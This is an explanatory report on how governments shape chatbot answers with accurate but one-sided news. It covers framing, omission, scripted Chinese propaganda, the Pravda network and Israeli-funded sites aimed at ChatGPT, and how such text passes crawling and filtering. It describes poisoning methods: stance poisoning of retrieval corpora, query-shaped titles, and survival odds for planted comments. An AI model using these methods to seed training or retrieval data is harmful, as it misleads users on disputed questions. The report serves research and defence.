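# State influence on AI answers through accurate but slanted content

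## What accurate but slanted content is and how a language model takes it in

Governments publish a great deal of news. Some own television channels and news agencies, some fund broadcasters without controlling their editorial decisions, and some send finished scripts to newspapers they do not own. Much of this news favours the government even though each sentence is accurate, because editors choose which facts to report and how to word them. Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are trained on huge collections of web text that include this news, and many can also retrieve it by searching the web while composing an answer. A person who asks a chatbot about a border dispute or a foreign president may therefore get an account slanted by a government's choices, even if every statement in it is true.

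### State media, framing and slant

An influence operation is an organised effort by a state or its agents to shape what an audience believes, openly or covertly. State media are news outlets that a government owns, funds or runs, and many have nothing to do with influence operations. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, describe a spectrum from editorially independent public broadcasters such as the BBC to state-controlled outlets such as Russia's RT. They take their labels from State Media Monitor, a database that sorts outlets into seven levels of control by funding, ownership and governance, and editorial control. An outlet is state-controlled if the government decides or has captured its editorial line; public funding alone is not enough.

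A government can also script articles in newspapers it does not own. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, use the term state-coordinated media for news text that a state scripts or curates, wherever it appears. Their Chinese examples include articles that commercial newspapers printed on the central government's orders. Most scholars would call this propaganda, but Waight and colleagues avoid the word because people also use it to attack media they dislike.

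Framing is the choice of words, context and causes through which an outlet presents a fact. Li and colleagues found an example in English-language coverage of Crimea, which Russia took over in 2014. Russian state media wrote that the peninsula "rejoined Russia", while Ukrainian state media wrote that Russia "annexed Ukraine's Crimea peninsula". Both report the same change of control, but "rejoined" implies a homecoming and "annexed" implies a seizure. Framing is not always clearly distinct from falsehood, because a fact-checker who read "rejoined" as a claim about lawful sovereignty might well mark it false.

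Slanted content is text whose factual claims are accurate but whose selection, emphasis or wording favours one side. Unlike a false claim, it contains no error to correct. It also differs from openly argued opinion. A columnist who writes that Crimea belongs to Russia states a conclusion, usually under a byline, and readers can argue with it or discount it. Slanted news leaves readers to draw the conclusion themselves from the facts they have.

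### Six true facts and a hundred articles

In an invented example, two countries, Arden and Belmar, both claim the island of Corrin, and six facts bear on the dispute. Three favour Arden: an 1884 treaty gave it the island, most islanders speak its language, and Belmar's coastguard sank an Arden fishing boat in 2019. The other three favour Belmar: it has governed the island since 1951, the islanders voted in 1998 to stay with it, and Arden's navy blockaded the harbour for nine days in 2021.

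Over a year, Arden's state news agency publishes a hundred articles about Corrin. Each one mentions only the treaty, the language and the fishing boat. A fact-checker would find no mistakes in their three hundred statements, but someone who read only these articles would think Belmar had no case.

All hundred articles leave out the same three facts, so the slant lies in the set more than in any single article. Even a fair newspaper might have run a short report on the sunken boat that didn't mention the blockade. To detect the slant, a checker has to ask what the whole set omits, and can only answer by learning about the referendum from another source.

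A local newspaper then publishes ten articles, each giving all six facts. The pool now holds 110 articles, all of which include Arden's facts and ten of which include Belmar's. Because the agency published ten times as many articles as the newspaper, someone who picks five at random has about a 62 percent chance of drawing only the agency's, and so of reading five accurate articles without learning that the islanders voted.

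*Factual Yet One-Sided* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) bases its definition of an attack on the same point. In this attack, called stance poisoning, an attacker adds factually correct but heavily one-sided documents to the collection from which a chatbot draws its evidence. The usual defences (fact-checking, comparison with outside knowledge, and looking for contradictions between documents) all depend on the hostile text containing an error, and here it contains none. Yang and colleagues therefore measure stance, the side an answer takes. They score each answer +1 for one side, −1 for the other and 0 for neutral, then average over many questions. Documents can be scored the same way. Arden's hundred articles score +1 each, the local newspaper's ten score 0, and the average for the whole pool is about +0.91.

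A model from the philosophy of science suggests that an audience can be misled just by selecting which true findings it sees. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) describes a simulation in which scientists gather evidence about competing theories and policy makers follow the results. In each round, a propagandist picks out the scientists' real findings that happen to favour the wrong theory and passes only those on to the policy makers. In many versions of the simulation, the scientists converge on the truth while the policy makers become almost certain of the wrong theory. Part of the effect comes from double counting, since a policy maker may receive the same result from both a scientist and the propagandist. Something similar happens on the web, where one news agency report can reappear on many sites.

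Unlike the island example, real disputes do not have three facts on each side, and a lopsided set of articles may simply reflect lopsided evidence. Yang and colleagues limit their definition to questions on which no single answer is universally accepted and the evidence supports more than one position. Any accusation of slant depends on a similar judgement about what a balanced set would have contained, and people on opposite sides will often disagree about that.

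### Two routes into an answer

The slower route is pretraining, the first and largest stage in building a model. Automated programs called crawlers copy pages from the web. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of such copies. Software then strips each page down to its text, removes duplicates and discards pages that look like junk or are in the wrong language. The remaining text is called a web corpus, and the model learns from it to predict how each passage continues. None of these steps checks for balance. If a hundred articles about Corrin pass the filters alongside ten others, the model gets far more practice at continuing sentences about the treaty than about the referendum.

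After pretraining, developers train the model further, on example conversations and human preferences among other things, to turn a text predictor into an assistant. This post-training can weaken what the model learned in pretraining. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted preferences between rival companies, such as Boeing and Airbus, in the pretraining text of small models. Ordinary post-training, with no planted text, reduced these preferences, with a greater reduction in the larger models. Graf and colleagues planted a handful of commercial claims, so their results don't show whether a political slant spread over thousands of news articles would fade in the same way.

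Retrieval is the faster route. When a user asks a question, the system searches the web or a stored collection and gives the model a few matching documents along with the question. The model writes its answer largely from those documents. If four out of five of them come from Arden's news agency, a faithful summary will lean towards Arden, and the more closely the model follows its sources, the more the summary will lean. The routes can also compound each other, since a model that already leans one way from pretraining may receive documents that lean the same way.

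Content can reach a model's answers much faster through retrieval than through pretraining. A model's pretraining text stops at a cutoff date, often many months before the public can use the model, and a publisher cannot know which pages the crawlers will copy or the filters will keep. Retrieval can bring a new page into answers within days. Andreyeva gives an example in *Taming the Machines*, though it concerns a false story rather than a slanted one. On 20 November 2025, a site in the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites, claimed that investigators had found jewels stolen from the Louvre at the home of an associate of Ukraine's president. Andreyeva asked four chatbots about the story. Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, confirmed it and cited sites from that network. A week later it described the story as unverified rumour.

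Slanted content is also harder to remove once a model has learned it. A chatbot's operator can block a website from retrieval at once, but *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), concludes that the only fix for a trained model is a full and extremely expensive retrain. This is probably too strong. Graf and colleagues write only that a remedy may require retraining from scratch, and in their own experiment ordinary post-training partly remedied the problem. Still, no developer can delete a single news agency from a finished model, and the agency's articles stay in the archive from which the next model may learn.

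A chatbot that searches the web usually lists links, so a careful reader can at least see that an answer about Corrin came from Arden's news agency. If the model learned the same content in pretraining, the reader cannot see the source, because the model keeps patterns from the text but loses the byline. Waight and colleagues describe this process as laundering government-manipulated content into "ostensibly objective text". One of the team told Princeton SPIA (2026), the university's school of public affairs, that models "separate the message from the messenger." But links are a weaker safeguard against slant than against lies. A user who follows them will find that every cited statement is true, and a web address does not show who decides what the site leaves out.

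### Deliberate poisoning and the by-products of media control

Poisoning means placing content in training data or a retrieval index to change what a model says. A controlled media system can have the same effect without anyone intending it. A propaganda ministry scripts news for its own citizens, censors remove the criticism, and a crawler copies what is left. Waight and colleagues say this mechanism is similar to poisoning but does not require intent, and they judge the influence so far to be "indirect and unintentional". In *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, a Good Authority article for a general audience, they add that they have no evidence that governments have deliberately tried to influence models in the past, though they expect such attempts in future.

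DFRLab, by contrast, considers the Pravda network "almost certainly intended" to shape what certain models say. The two judgements conflict less than they seem to, because Waight and colleagues studied mainly a domestic press with a huge human readership and an obvious purpose apart from AI, while DFRLab examined websites that hardly anyone reads.

A model's slanted answers do not show what caused the slant. Suppose a chatbot takes Arden's side over Corrin when questioned in Arden's language. Arden's government may have flooded the web to bring this about, or it may only have controlled its own press. Ordinary people writing in that language may favour their own country without any prompting from the state. If an Arden company built the chatbot, the law may have required it to suppress the other side. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* distinguishes rules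 of this kind, which Chinese regulators impose on developers, from bias that a model inherits from its data. The company's staff may also have made their own choices in post-training. All of these can produce the same paragraph about the treaty and the fishing boat. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* faces this difficulty with real models, because a developer's home region affects the training text, the supported languages and the moderation rules all at once, and outsiders cannot see inside the system to separate their effects.

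Evidence of intent has to come from outside the model, and so far most of it is circumstantial. The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, inferred the Pravda network's purpose from its design. The sites had no search function, scrolled badly and drew few visitors, which suggested that the operators were writing for crawlers. The group noted that the operators might also want to saturate the internet so that people and reference sites pick up the material, and to exploit people's tendency to believe what they see repeatedly from several sources. Open admissions are rarer. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, quote John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, telling Russian officials that "we can actually change worldwide AI." His statement shows what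 he hoped to do, but not who directs the Pravda network or whether the plan worked.

The same American Sunlight Project investigation, *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (26 February 2025), introduced the phrase "LLM grooming" for the suspected tactic. It distinguished the tactic from ordinary search optimisation by its malign intent to make AI systems more likely to reproduce "a certain narrative or worldview". That wording doesn't require the narrative to be false, so a campaign of a hundred accurate articles about Corrin, aimed at crawlers, would qualify.

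In use, the phrase has narrowed toward false claims. Andreyeva describes grooming as flooding the web with coordinated falsehoods. EUvsDisinfo, the European Union's project against Russian disinformation, writes of training models to reproduce "manipulative narratives and disinformation", which leaves some room for slant. A researcher at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) defines it as seeding coordinated false claims and doubts that it works; in her quick trial, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot rejected two false stories about Ukraine. Sadeghi and Blachez counted how often ten chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network. Testing with false claims is reasonable because there is a clear right answer. But a chatbot could reject every one of them and still tell users about Arden's treaty without mentioning the referendum.

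## How states slant the news while keeping to true facts

An editor in a state newsroom can favour the government without printing a falsehood in many ways, such as by choosing which events to cover and which verbs to use. A ministry can then place the resulting articles in many newspapers or release them under another name.

### Choosing the subjects

Li and colleagues compared what two governments at war chose to report, using 269,001 articles from Russian and Ukrainian state-controlled outlets. Language models broke each article into short factual statements, discarding opinions and predictions, and software sorted the statements into topics. Nobody checked the statements for truth, so the comparison covers what the outlets presented as fact.

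In English, Russian outlets supplied 215,984 articles, almost half of them from RT, while Ukrainian outlets supplied 4,066, nearly all from the news agency Ukrinform. More than 1,100 of the 1,476 English topics contained statements from Russian outlets only. The Ukrainian outlets wrote mostly about Ukraine, while the Russian outlets covered the world, including real stories that were awkward for Western governments, such as Edward Snowden's asylum and the civil war in Libya. Someone looking for free English-language news about Libya could therefore become a regular reader of RT without having any interest in Russia's case against Ukraine.

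Part of that gap arises because one side publishes about fifty times as much as the other, so many small topics would lack statements from the smaller side even if both newsrooms had the same interests. The articles in each country's own language allow a fairer comparison because the two collections are nearly equal in size, with 432,329 Russian statements and 428,557 Ukrainian ones. In these collections, 236 of 247 topics contain statements from both sides.

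In their native-language coverage of Crimea, Russian and Ukrainian outlets each gave more room to a newsworthy subject that suited their government. Russian outlets supplied 96 percent of the statements about the Kerch Strait Bridge, which Russia built to connect the peninsula to its own territory. Ukrainian outlets supplied 68 percent of those about the Mejlis, the Crimean Tatars' representative body, which Russia has banned.

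States can also slant accurate news by choosing when to release it. In March 2023, around President Biden's second Summit for Democracy, the English-language channel of China Global Television Network (CGTN), a Chinese state broadcaster, issued a press release for *The Legacy of War*, a documentary about the Iraq War. DFRLab counts the release among the counter-narratives that Chinese state media pushed against the United States before the summit. The war's twentieth anniversary did fall that month, and a fact-checker would have no reason to object to the announcement. But issuing it around the time of the summit encouraged readers to weigh American talk of democracy against the invasion.

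### Leaving facts out

To document an omission, researchers have to know what an outlet could have printed, which they can sometimes learn from a written rule. The China Media Project describes a list of approved news sources that China's internet regulator introduced in 2015. Digital platforms may republish news only from sources on the list, which excludes foreign media and public accounts on the social networks WeChat and Weibo. The list grew from 1,358 sources in 2021 to 1,456 in 2025, with most of the additions at provincial level. A news portal that follows the rule can publish only accurate stories and still omit anything that only an unapproved reporter found out, without the regulator having to review individual stories.

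Comparing coverage from two sides can also reveal slant. Russian outlets reported that 96.77 percent of voters in the Republic of Crimea chose to join Russia in the 2014 referendum. Ukrainian outlets reported that the vote took place under pressure from the Russian military. The Russian reports gave the official count accurately, and both accounts can be true. But readers who see only the Russian reports will take the vote for a landslide, because they won't know of the reported military pressure that would make them doubt the result.

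The same pattern appears in coverage of the North Crimean Canal, which used to carry water from mainland Ukraine to Crimea. Russian outlets described Crimea's water shortage after the canal closed and Russian plans for desalination, while Ukrainian outlets concentrated on infrastructure on the mainland. Li and colleagues based this part of their comparison on the output of a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which read the statements with the countries' names removed and the two sources in random order. This guards against the model favouring one side, but the result is still one model's description of the coverage and doesn't include a count of how many articles left something out.

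A state can also omit facts by choosing when a story starts. Sludge's *How Trump's Former Digital Guru Is Shaping AI Narratives About Iran for Israel* (2026) describes websites that a US firm, Clock Tower X, runs for the Israeli government. They presented the killing of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, as the inevitable outcome of a conflict that Iran started in 1979, the year of its Islamic revolution. An Iranian state editor would more likely begin in 1953, when American and British intelligence helped overthrow an Iranian prime minister. Both accounts could contain only real events and still lead readers to different conclusions about who the aggressor was.

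### Choosing the words

Loaded wording can be a single verb, as with "rejoined" and "annexed", or it can run through a whole report, as in coverage of a naval clash in the Kerch Strait on 25 November 2018. The Russian outlets said that three Ukrainian vessels "illegally traversed the Russian maritime border" and that Russia restrained over 20 sailors when it arrested the vessels. The Ukrainian outlets said that Russian border ships "fired on and seized" three vessels on their way from Odesa to Mariupol and captured 24 sailors.

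The two versions agree on the number of ships and roughly on the number of sailors. "Arrested" makes the event a police matter, while "captured" makes it an act of war. The Ukrainian version also mentions the shooting and the ships' destination, which the Russian sentences that Li and colleagues print beside it do not. "Illegally", like "rejoined", comes close to a claim about sovereignty, because its accuracy depends on whose waters these were.

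To find out which features best separate Russian from Ukrainian articles, the researchers wrote 19 yes-or-no questions with the help of a language model and applied them to English-language articles about Crimea. In each of ten rounds, software picked the question whose answer was likely to leave the least doubt about which side an article came from, and a language model answered it from the text. The software chose "Does the article describe Crimea as part of Russia?" for 93.9 percent of the sampled articles, and a question about whether the article mainly discussed diplomatic negotiations for 85.7 percent.

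Much of the sorting therefore relied on two questions, one about wording and one about subject matter. The percentages are less striking than they look, though, because ten rounds use 10 of the 19 questions, so an average question would come up for about 53 percent of articles. The percentages also measure how often the software selected a question as useful, not how often it identified the right country in the end.

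### One script for many newspapers

A government that controls the press can have the same slanted article printed everywhere on the same day. Four of the researchers behind the 2026 study of state media and language models had already measured this practice in China. *The decade-long growth of government-authored news media in China under Xi Jinping* (Waight, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) calls it scripted propaganda, meaning the coerced reprinting of government-written articles with light changes.

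SCCEI's *Speaking with One Voice*, a brief from a Stanford University centre that studies China's economy and institutions, explains how researchers traced the scripts. They collected 11 million articles that 46 local newspapers published between 2012 and 2022, and looked for groups of near-identical articles appearing in at least ten of the papers on the same day. Ordinary syndicated material, such as weather reports and football results, rarely formed groups that large. They then compared the pattern with more than 1,000 leaked propaganda orders. Some papers may still have reprinted a big political story without being told to, particularly on days when every editor knew what the leadership expected.

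Scripts made up 6.1 percent of articles in Communist Party newspapers in 2012 and 7.8 percent in 2022. The share was lower in commercial newspapers, but the brief gives inconsistent figures, with a rise from 2 to 4 percent in one place and from 4 to 6 percent in another. These averages understate how visible scripts were to readers. On the front pages of Party papers, the share rose from 6.7 percent in 2012 to 20.3 percent in 2021, and during major political meetings scripts could exceed half of all articles. About a tenth of the headline stories on Sina.com, a popular portal, were also scripts.

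Scripts accounted for 40.6 percent of articles on diplomacy and 19.9 percent of those on national politics and ideology, but only 4.1 percent of those on everyday livelihood issues. Even so, the researchers identified as a script a May 2012 report, factual in tone, on heavy rain and the official response to it. Such a report can serve the government without containing any errors, for example by describing how quickly rescuers arrived and omitting who neglected the drains.

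Scripting and omission occurred together in the first weeks of COVID-19. In a separate collection of 1.07 million articles from 708 newspapers, coverage of the disease stayed below 50 articles a day for most of the period before the Wuhan lockdown of 23 January 2020, and nearly all of it was scripted. Coverage jumped to 1,250 articles on 21 January and settled at 10,000 to 15,000 a day after the lockdown. The later scripts included case counts, treatments and unemployment, so the government supplied much of the factual record as well as the opinion. SCCEI does not say how many of those facts were accurate, and the tracing method could not have shown this because it only detects copying.

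Waight and colleagues took 530,694 scripted articles from this work and added 198,872 from Xuexi Qiangguo, a mobile app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought and passes on approved news from official sources. Alibaba developed the app, reportedly with the Party's Publicity Department. Readers of Xuexi Qiangguo know to expect the official view, whereas a scripted article in a commercial newspaper looks like the newspaper's own reporting. The team used the two collections as a reference set to search for state text in the data that trains language models.

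### Hiding where a story came from

Readers discount a government's praise of itself, so governments have a reason to publish through someone else. In 2024, Google's Threat Intelligence Group gave the name Glassbridge to a network of Chinese public relations firms that publish on behalf of Chinese state media. DFRLab says the firms use both open and clandestine methods to distribute state articles "under new guises and to new audiences." Google reported that the firms ran sites posing as independent news outlets, and that it had blocked more than a thousand of these sites from Google News and Google Discover since 2022.

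The same sites carry press releases that ordinary advertisers pay for. This gives the firms a legitimate business and surrounds the state's articles with commercial announcements. It also makes the intent behind any single page hard to establish, since a PR firm may have placed a flattering article about Beijing because someone paid for it, just as it would place one about a new kitchen appliance.

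Democracies have also hidden the origin of true stories, and one American case fits the definition of slanted content more closely than most documented cases. In November 2005, Mazzetti and Daragahi of the *Los Angeles Times* revealed in *U.S. Military Covertly Pays to Run Stories in Iraqi Press* that American troops were writing articles, and that a contractor, the Lincoln Group, was having them translated and placed in Baghdad newspapers as independent journalism. Officials told them that the articles were basically factual but gave only one side and left out anything that might reflect badly on the American or Iraqi governments.

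More openly, the United States funds international broadcasters such as Voice of America through its Agency for Global Media. Li and colleagues note that State Media Monitor moved the agency from its independent categories to its state-controlled ones in 2025. This change reflects a judgement about who controls the newsroom and does not show whether the coverage became more slanted.

The Pravda network does the same on a far larger scale, and with much less care about truth. The American Sunlight Project estimated that the network publishes at least 3.6 million articles a year. Sadeghi and Blachez counted about 150 web domains in dozens of languages and found no original reporting on them. The sites copy material from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin commentators and government bodies, and publish it under names that suggest local news portals. DFRLab adds that the network's English site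 is easy to copy because its instructions to crawlers link to a sitemap, a directory of the site's pages, so a program can collect the pages without discovering each one itself.

Nobody knows precisely how much of this output is false. Sadeghi and Blachez identified 207 provably false claims, and the invented story about the stolen Louvre jewels shows that the network also spreads fabrications quickly. But that count doesn't give the percentage of articles that are false, because one falsehood may fill thousands of pages in different languages and nobody has checked most of the rest. The network also copies a great deal of routine material from state news agencies, such as official statements and reports of meetings, that is accurate in what it reports. Its output is therefore a mixture of true and false content in unknown proportions, and its effect on chatbots is evidence about slanted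 content only where the particular claim was true.

### Contracts to influence chatbots

Governments rarely disclose plans to influence chatbots, but Israel's became public because US law requires firms doing political work for foreign governments to register with the Justice Department and file their contracts. In 2025 Israel's foreign ministry hired Clock Tower X through the media company Havas. Brad Parscale, a former manager of Donald Trump's presidential campaign, runs Clock Tower X.

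Axios' *Former Trump campaign manager registers to advocate for Israel* (2025) reported the contract terms from the filing. The stated purpose was a national campaign against antisemitism, with at least 80 percent of the content aimed at young adults and at least 50 million digital impressions a month. The firm also had to build websites and content to deliver "GPT framing results on GPT conversations". The contract does not explain that phrase, but Parscale confirmed to the Washington Examiner that he was using the sites to influence search results and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude (*Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT into promoting pro-war messaging*).

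The newspaper found at least 11 sites, each with its own identity and subject. Innovascope covers Israeli technology, Econora covers trade with the United States, and Compassion Pulse tells stories of wartime suffering that are critical of Israel's enemies. Such stories can be true and still slanted, because the site chooses whose victims to write about. All the sites disclose that they belong to Clock Tower X and work on behalf of Israel. The Intercept's *Ex-Trump Campaign Chief Funneled Millions of Israeli Government Money to His Longtime Allies' Companies* (2026) points out that this disclosure does little for chatbot users, who would have to ask for sources, follow the link and scroll to the foot of the page to see it.

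Parscale defends the material as accurate. "Ensuring that accurate information is represented in search and AI systems is ethical," he told the Washington Examiner. Some of it is sober in tone. One text that Clock Tower X (2026) filed in February explains the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's widely used definition of antisemitism. It correctly describes the alliance as an intergovernmental body founded in 1998, then says that a close reading of the definition "shows that it protects political criticism". This wording presents a disputed position as a finding. The critics who dispute it include Kenneth Stern, the definition's lead drafter, who has objected to its use against political speech. Other material goes much further. The Intercept describes a video from the campaign which claims that the narrative of suffering in Gaza was manufactured.

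How much of the contract money Israel spent on influencing chatbots is unknown, and it could be a small part of the total. The contract began at $6 million, and Clock Tower X had received over $15 million by May 2026. In June, Clock Tower X (2026) filed a schedule of seven monthly payments of $4.5 million for April to October, or $31.5 million. YAC News' *DOJ filings show Israel's $46.5m Parscale contract included a plan to manipulate* (2026) gives a total that matches the sum of $15 million and $31.5 million. But the June filing lists every payment as digital advertising and does not repeat the clause about GPT. The Intercept traced $6 million to a company that sends AI-written text messages and almost $5 million to a political consultancy.

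A second Israeli project was cheaper and aimed more narrowly at AI tools. *124 reports in nine days* (Wullman, 2026) describes the Hanover Institute, an Israel-backed think tank that published 124 reports on Gaza, genocide and antisemitism in nine days, using technology designed to get content cited by ChatGPT and similar tools. YAC News reports that AI wrote most of them. Novara Media's *Israel Is Trying to Game ChatGPT Results About Gaza and the IDF* (2026) puts the cost at $100,000. Novara Media is a left-wing outlet strongly critical of Israel, but readers can easily verify its observation that the anonymous articles have titles phrased as questions a person might type into a chatbot, such as "Who Is the Aggressor in the Israel-Palestine Conflict?" A page whose title matches the user's question is likely to come up when a chatbot searches.

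Reports differ on whether these efforts worked. The Washington Examiner could not get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to cite the Clock Tower X sites, but YAC News later reported that Perplexity, Copilot and ChatGPT had cited material from the Israeli campaigns. Neither result measures a change in what the chatbots told people.

### Accurate stories that misled more people than false ones

Whether slant deserves as much attention as falsehood depends partly on how much it changes minds. The best estimates come from American vaccine news, where the publishers were mostly ordinary media companies. In *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) estimated the effect of 13,206 vaccine-related links that circulated on Facebook in early 2021, during the US COVID-19 vaccine rollout.

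The researchers estimated a story's influence by multiplying the number of people who saw it by how much it affected each of them. To measure the effect, they ran experiments in which 18,725 people saw vaccine headlines and said how likely they were to get vaccinated. The experiments could cover only a small fraction of the links, so the researchers used crowd workers' ratings and machine learning to predict the effect of the rest. They then multiplied each predicted effect by Facebook's view counts, which covered about 233 million US users.

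Links that fact-checkers had flagged as false did more harm per view than unflagged stories that encouraged doubt about vaccines, but they reached far fewer people. They received only 8.7 million views, 0.3 percent of the 2.7 billion views of vaccine links in those months. The most prominent unflagged story, from the *Chicago Tribune*, was about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination, with the cause still under investigation. Almost 55 million people saw it, more than six times the views of all the flagged links together. The headline was accurate but did not indicate how rare such deaths were. Overall, the researchers estimated that flagged falsehoods lowered intentions to get vaccinated by 0.05 percentage points per user and that unflagged sceptical stories lowered them by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much.

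The size of that ratio depends on several assumptions. It measures effects on stated intentions, and for most links those effects are predicted. "Unflagged" is also looser than "accurate", since fact-checkers review only some of what circulates and will have missed some falsehoods. Still, most of the difference comes from the number of views, which Facebook recorded directly, and only an enormous error in the estimated persuasiveness of a headline would reverse it.

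No government planned the *Tribune* story, and the 46-fold ratio for vaccine news may not hold for other topics, such as a border dispute. Li and colleagues cite separate evidence that state media can persuade, a 19-country experiment by Mattingly and colleagues (2025) in which Chinese state media convinced a global audience that China's political and economic model was superior. The advantage in reach is the part of the Facebook result most likely to carry over to state media. Mainstream newspapers, social networks and search engines had good reasons to carry the story about the doctor and to restrict the flagged ones, and an accurate article from a state news agency passes the same checks.

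## How state content gets into training data

For a news article to enter a language model's training data, a crawler needs permission to fetch the page, and its download has to include the article. Filters then discard most of the downloaded text. State outlets have an advantage at some of these steps. Their biggest advantage is at the permission step, because many independent publishers now block crawlers.

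Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so researchers study Common Crawl and the open corpora that developers make from it. Most of the measurements come from three of these corpora: FineWeb, from the company Hugging Face; Dolma 3, which supplied text for the open Olmo 3 models; and CulturaX, which covers 167 languages.

### Permission to crawl

A website's owner can post a file called robots.txt that lists which crawlers should stay away from which pages. The file is only a request, but the main crawlers seem to follow it. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) cites two studies in which the crawlers of Common Crawl, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta did so.

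News publishers began using robots.txt against AI developers in 2023, when OpenAI announced its crawler, GPTBot. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared sites that the rating organisation Media Bias/Fact Check considers reputable with those it considers sources of misinformation. The share of reputable sites that disallowed Common Crawl's crawler entirely rose from 4.8 percent in September 2023 to 32.8 percent by January 2024 and 48.3 percent by May 2025. Among the misinformation sites, it rose from 1.0 to 3.1 percent.

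Actual access may differ less than these figures suggest, because a server can also refuse a crawler outright. When the researchers sent requests under the name of Anthropic's ClaudeBot, about a quarter of the sites in each group refused them. They did not run this test for Common Crawl's crawler.

An agency that publishes accurate but one-sided news might belong to neither group, so the figures are only indirect evidence about state media. They do suggest which publishers have a reason to block crawlers. A newspaper that depends on subscriptions loses money if a chatbot provides its reporting for free, whereas a government that pays for news wants people to read it. Waight and colleagues suggest that state-owned outlets often have no paywall because they have escaped the financial pressure that weakened the press in democracies. But some publishers without that pressure also block crawlers.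 Australia's ABC, a publicly funded broadcaster, had blocked GPTBot by August 2023.

Blocking a crawler does not remove the pages it has already collected. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) points out that Common Crawl applies a site's restrictions only at the time of crawling, so older parts of the archive still hold pages from sites that now refuse it. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that more than 20 percent of the pre-2024 text in FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb that Hugging Face selected for educational quality, came from domains that now bar Common Crawl from those same pages. A model trained on the whole archive can therefore still learn about the 2014 annexation of Crimea from independent newspapers, but the archive will hold fewer such sources on the events of 2025.

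Some of the largest developers can also pay for access to sites that would otherwise block their crawlers. *Le Monde*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* allow OpenAI's crawlers under licensing agreements but block others. OpenAI's private data may therefore have a better balance of news than the open corpora, on which smaller developers depend more heavily.

### From web page to plain text

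Common Crawl saves a page's HTML, the code a server sends when someone requests the page, but does not run any programs in it. Many modern sites send a nearly empty page and then load the article with a program that runs in the reader's browser, so Common Crawl saves the page without the article.

DFRLab found that Common Crawl had visited many of the sites run by Glassbridge, a network of Chinese PR firms that republish state media. None of the archived pages that DFRLab spot-checked contained any article text. Paid press releases on the same sites were archived because their text was in the HTML. The page template, probably chosen for reasons unrelated to AI, had kept the state articles out. Graf and colleagues found that automated advertisements fail to get into training data for the same reason, since the saved page contains an empty slot instead of the advertisement.

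Extraction software next strips menus and other boilerplate from each page. Simple rules filter out pages from blocked addresses, very short pages, and pages full of symbols or repeated lines. After a language filter, a quality filter scores each page, often by how closely it resembles writing that developers consider good, such as Wikipedia articles or educational material.

A developer could add a state outlet to the list of blocked addresses. The other filters assess the text regardless of who published it, so a news agency's edited prose should usually pass, whatever it leaves out. This is an inference from how the filters work, and comparing pass rates for state and independent outlets would test it more directly.

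Deduplication, the removal of repeated text, removes only some copies of a script that a government has printed in many newspapers, because a page that quotes half the script among other material does not count as a duplicate. Developers may also remove duplicates only within each crawl of the web. Hugging Face does this for FineWeb because models trained on text with duplicates removed across all crawls performed worse. An article that stays online for years can therefore enter the corpus several times.

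### The odds for one comment

Graf and colleagues estimated the chance of getting through the whole pipeline for one kind of text, comments that outsiders post under articles on other people's websites. They multiply three probabilities:

P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered)

P(injectable) is the chance that a crawled page has a place for outsiders to post. P(captured) is the chance that a comment on such a page survives download and text extraction. P(not filtered) is the chance that a page with a surviving comment also passes the filters.

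The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a December 2025 crawl and found comment sections on 3.4 percent of them. They replaced the comments with test text in their own copies of those pages, without posting anything on real websites, then ran the copies through extraction and the Dolma 3 filters. Extraction kept 71.9 percent of the test comments, and 5.5 percent of the pages that still contained one passed the filters. Multiplying the three rates gives an estimate of about 0.13 percent, which means about 134 of every 100,000 crawled pages would reach the corpus with the test text included.

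Most of the loss occurs in the filters. The simple rules kept 28.8 percent of pages, the language filter kept 40.4 percent of those, and the quality filter kept 47.1 percent of the rest. Much of this loss has little to do with the comments. Dolma 3 is an English corpus, so its language filter removes foreign pages regardless of the comments on them, and pages with their original comments passed at a similar overall rate, 7.2 percent. English pages would pass more often, at a rate of about 13.6 percent if the other two filters treated all languages alike.

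Graf and colleagues note that 0.13 percent is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, which is 0.067 percent of documents. The comparison is loose, because the first figure is a share of the pages crawled and the second a share of the documents kept. The 0.13 percent is also calculated as if someone had posted on every page with a comment section. It measures the opportunity to place propaganda in comments, not how much has been placed there.

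The estimate applies only to comments in the Dolma 3 pipeline. The same calculation for automated advertisements gives a result close to zero. Another developer might filter more strictly or remove comments altogether, and the large companies' own crawlers may visit different pages from Common Crawl's. The 3.4 percent may also be too high, because some sites that display comments have defences against automated posting that are not visible in a saved page.

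The first factor does not apply to a state's own news site, since a government needs nobody's permission to publish there. The relevant factor is instead the chance that a crawler visits the page, which will vary between outlets and which this experiment did not measure. Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training on it. When Graf and colleagues tried this, rewriting removed odd-looking strings of planted text but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims that read like ordinary prose, as slanted news does.

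### How much state media the corpora hold

Li and colleagues measured the state media content that had passed FineWeb's filters. They compiled 1,183 web addresses of state media outlets and extracted every matching page from FineWeb, which covers English from 2013 to mid-2025, and from its companion FineWeb-2, which covers other languages to mid-2024. The resulting dataset, WorldStateMedia, contains 118 million articles from 136 countries in 114 languages.

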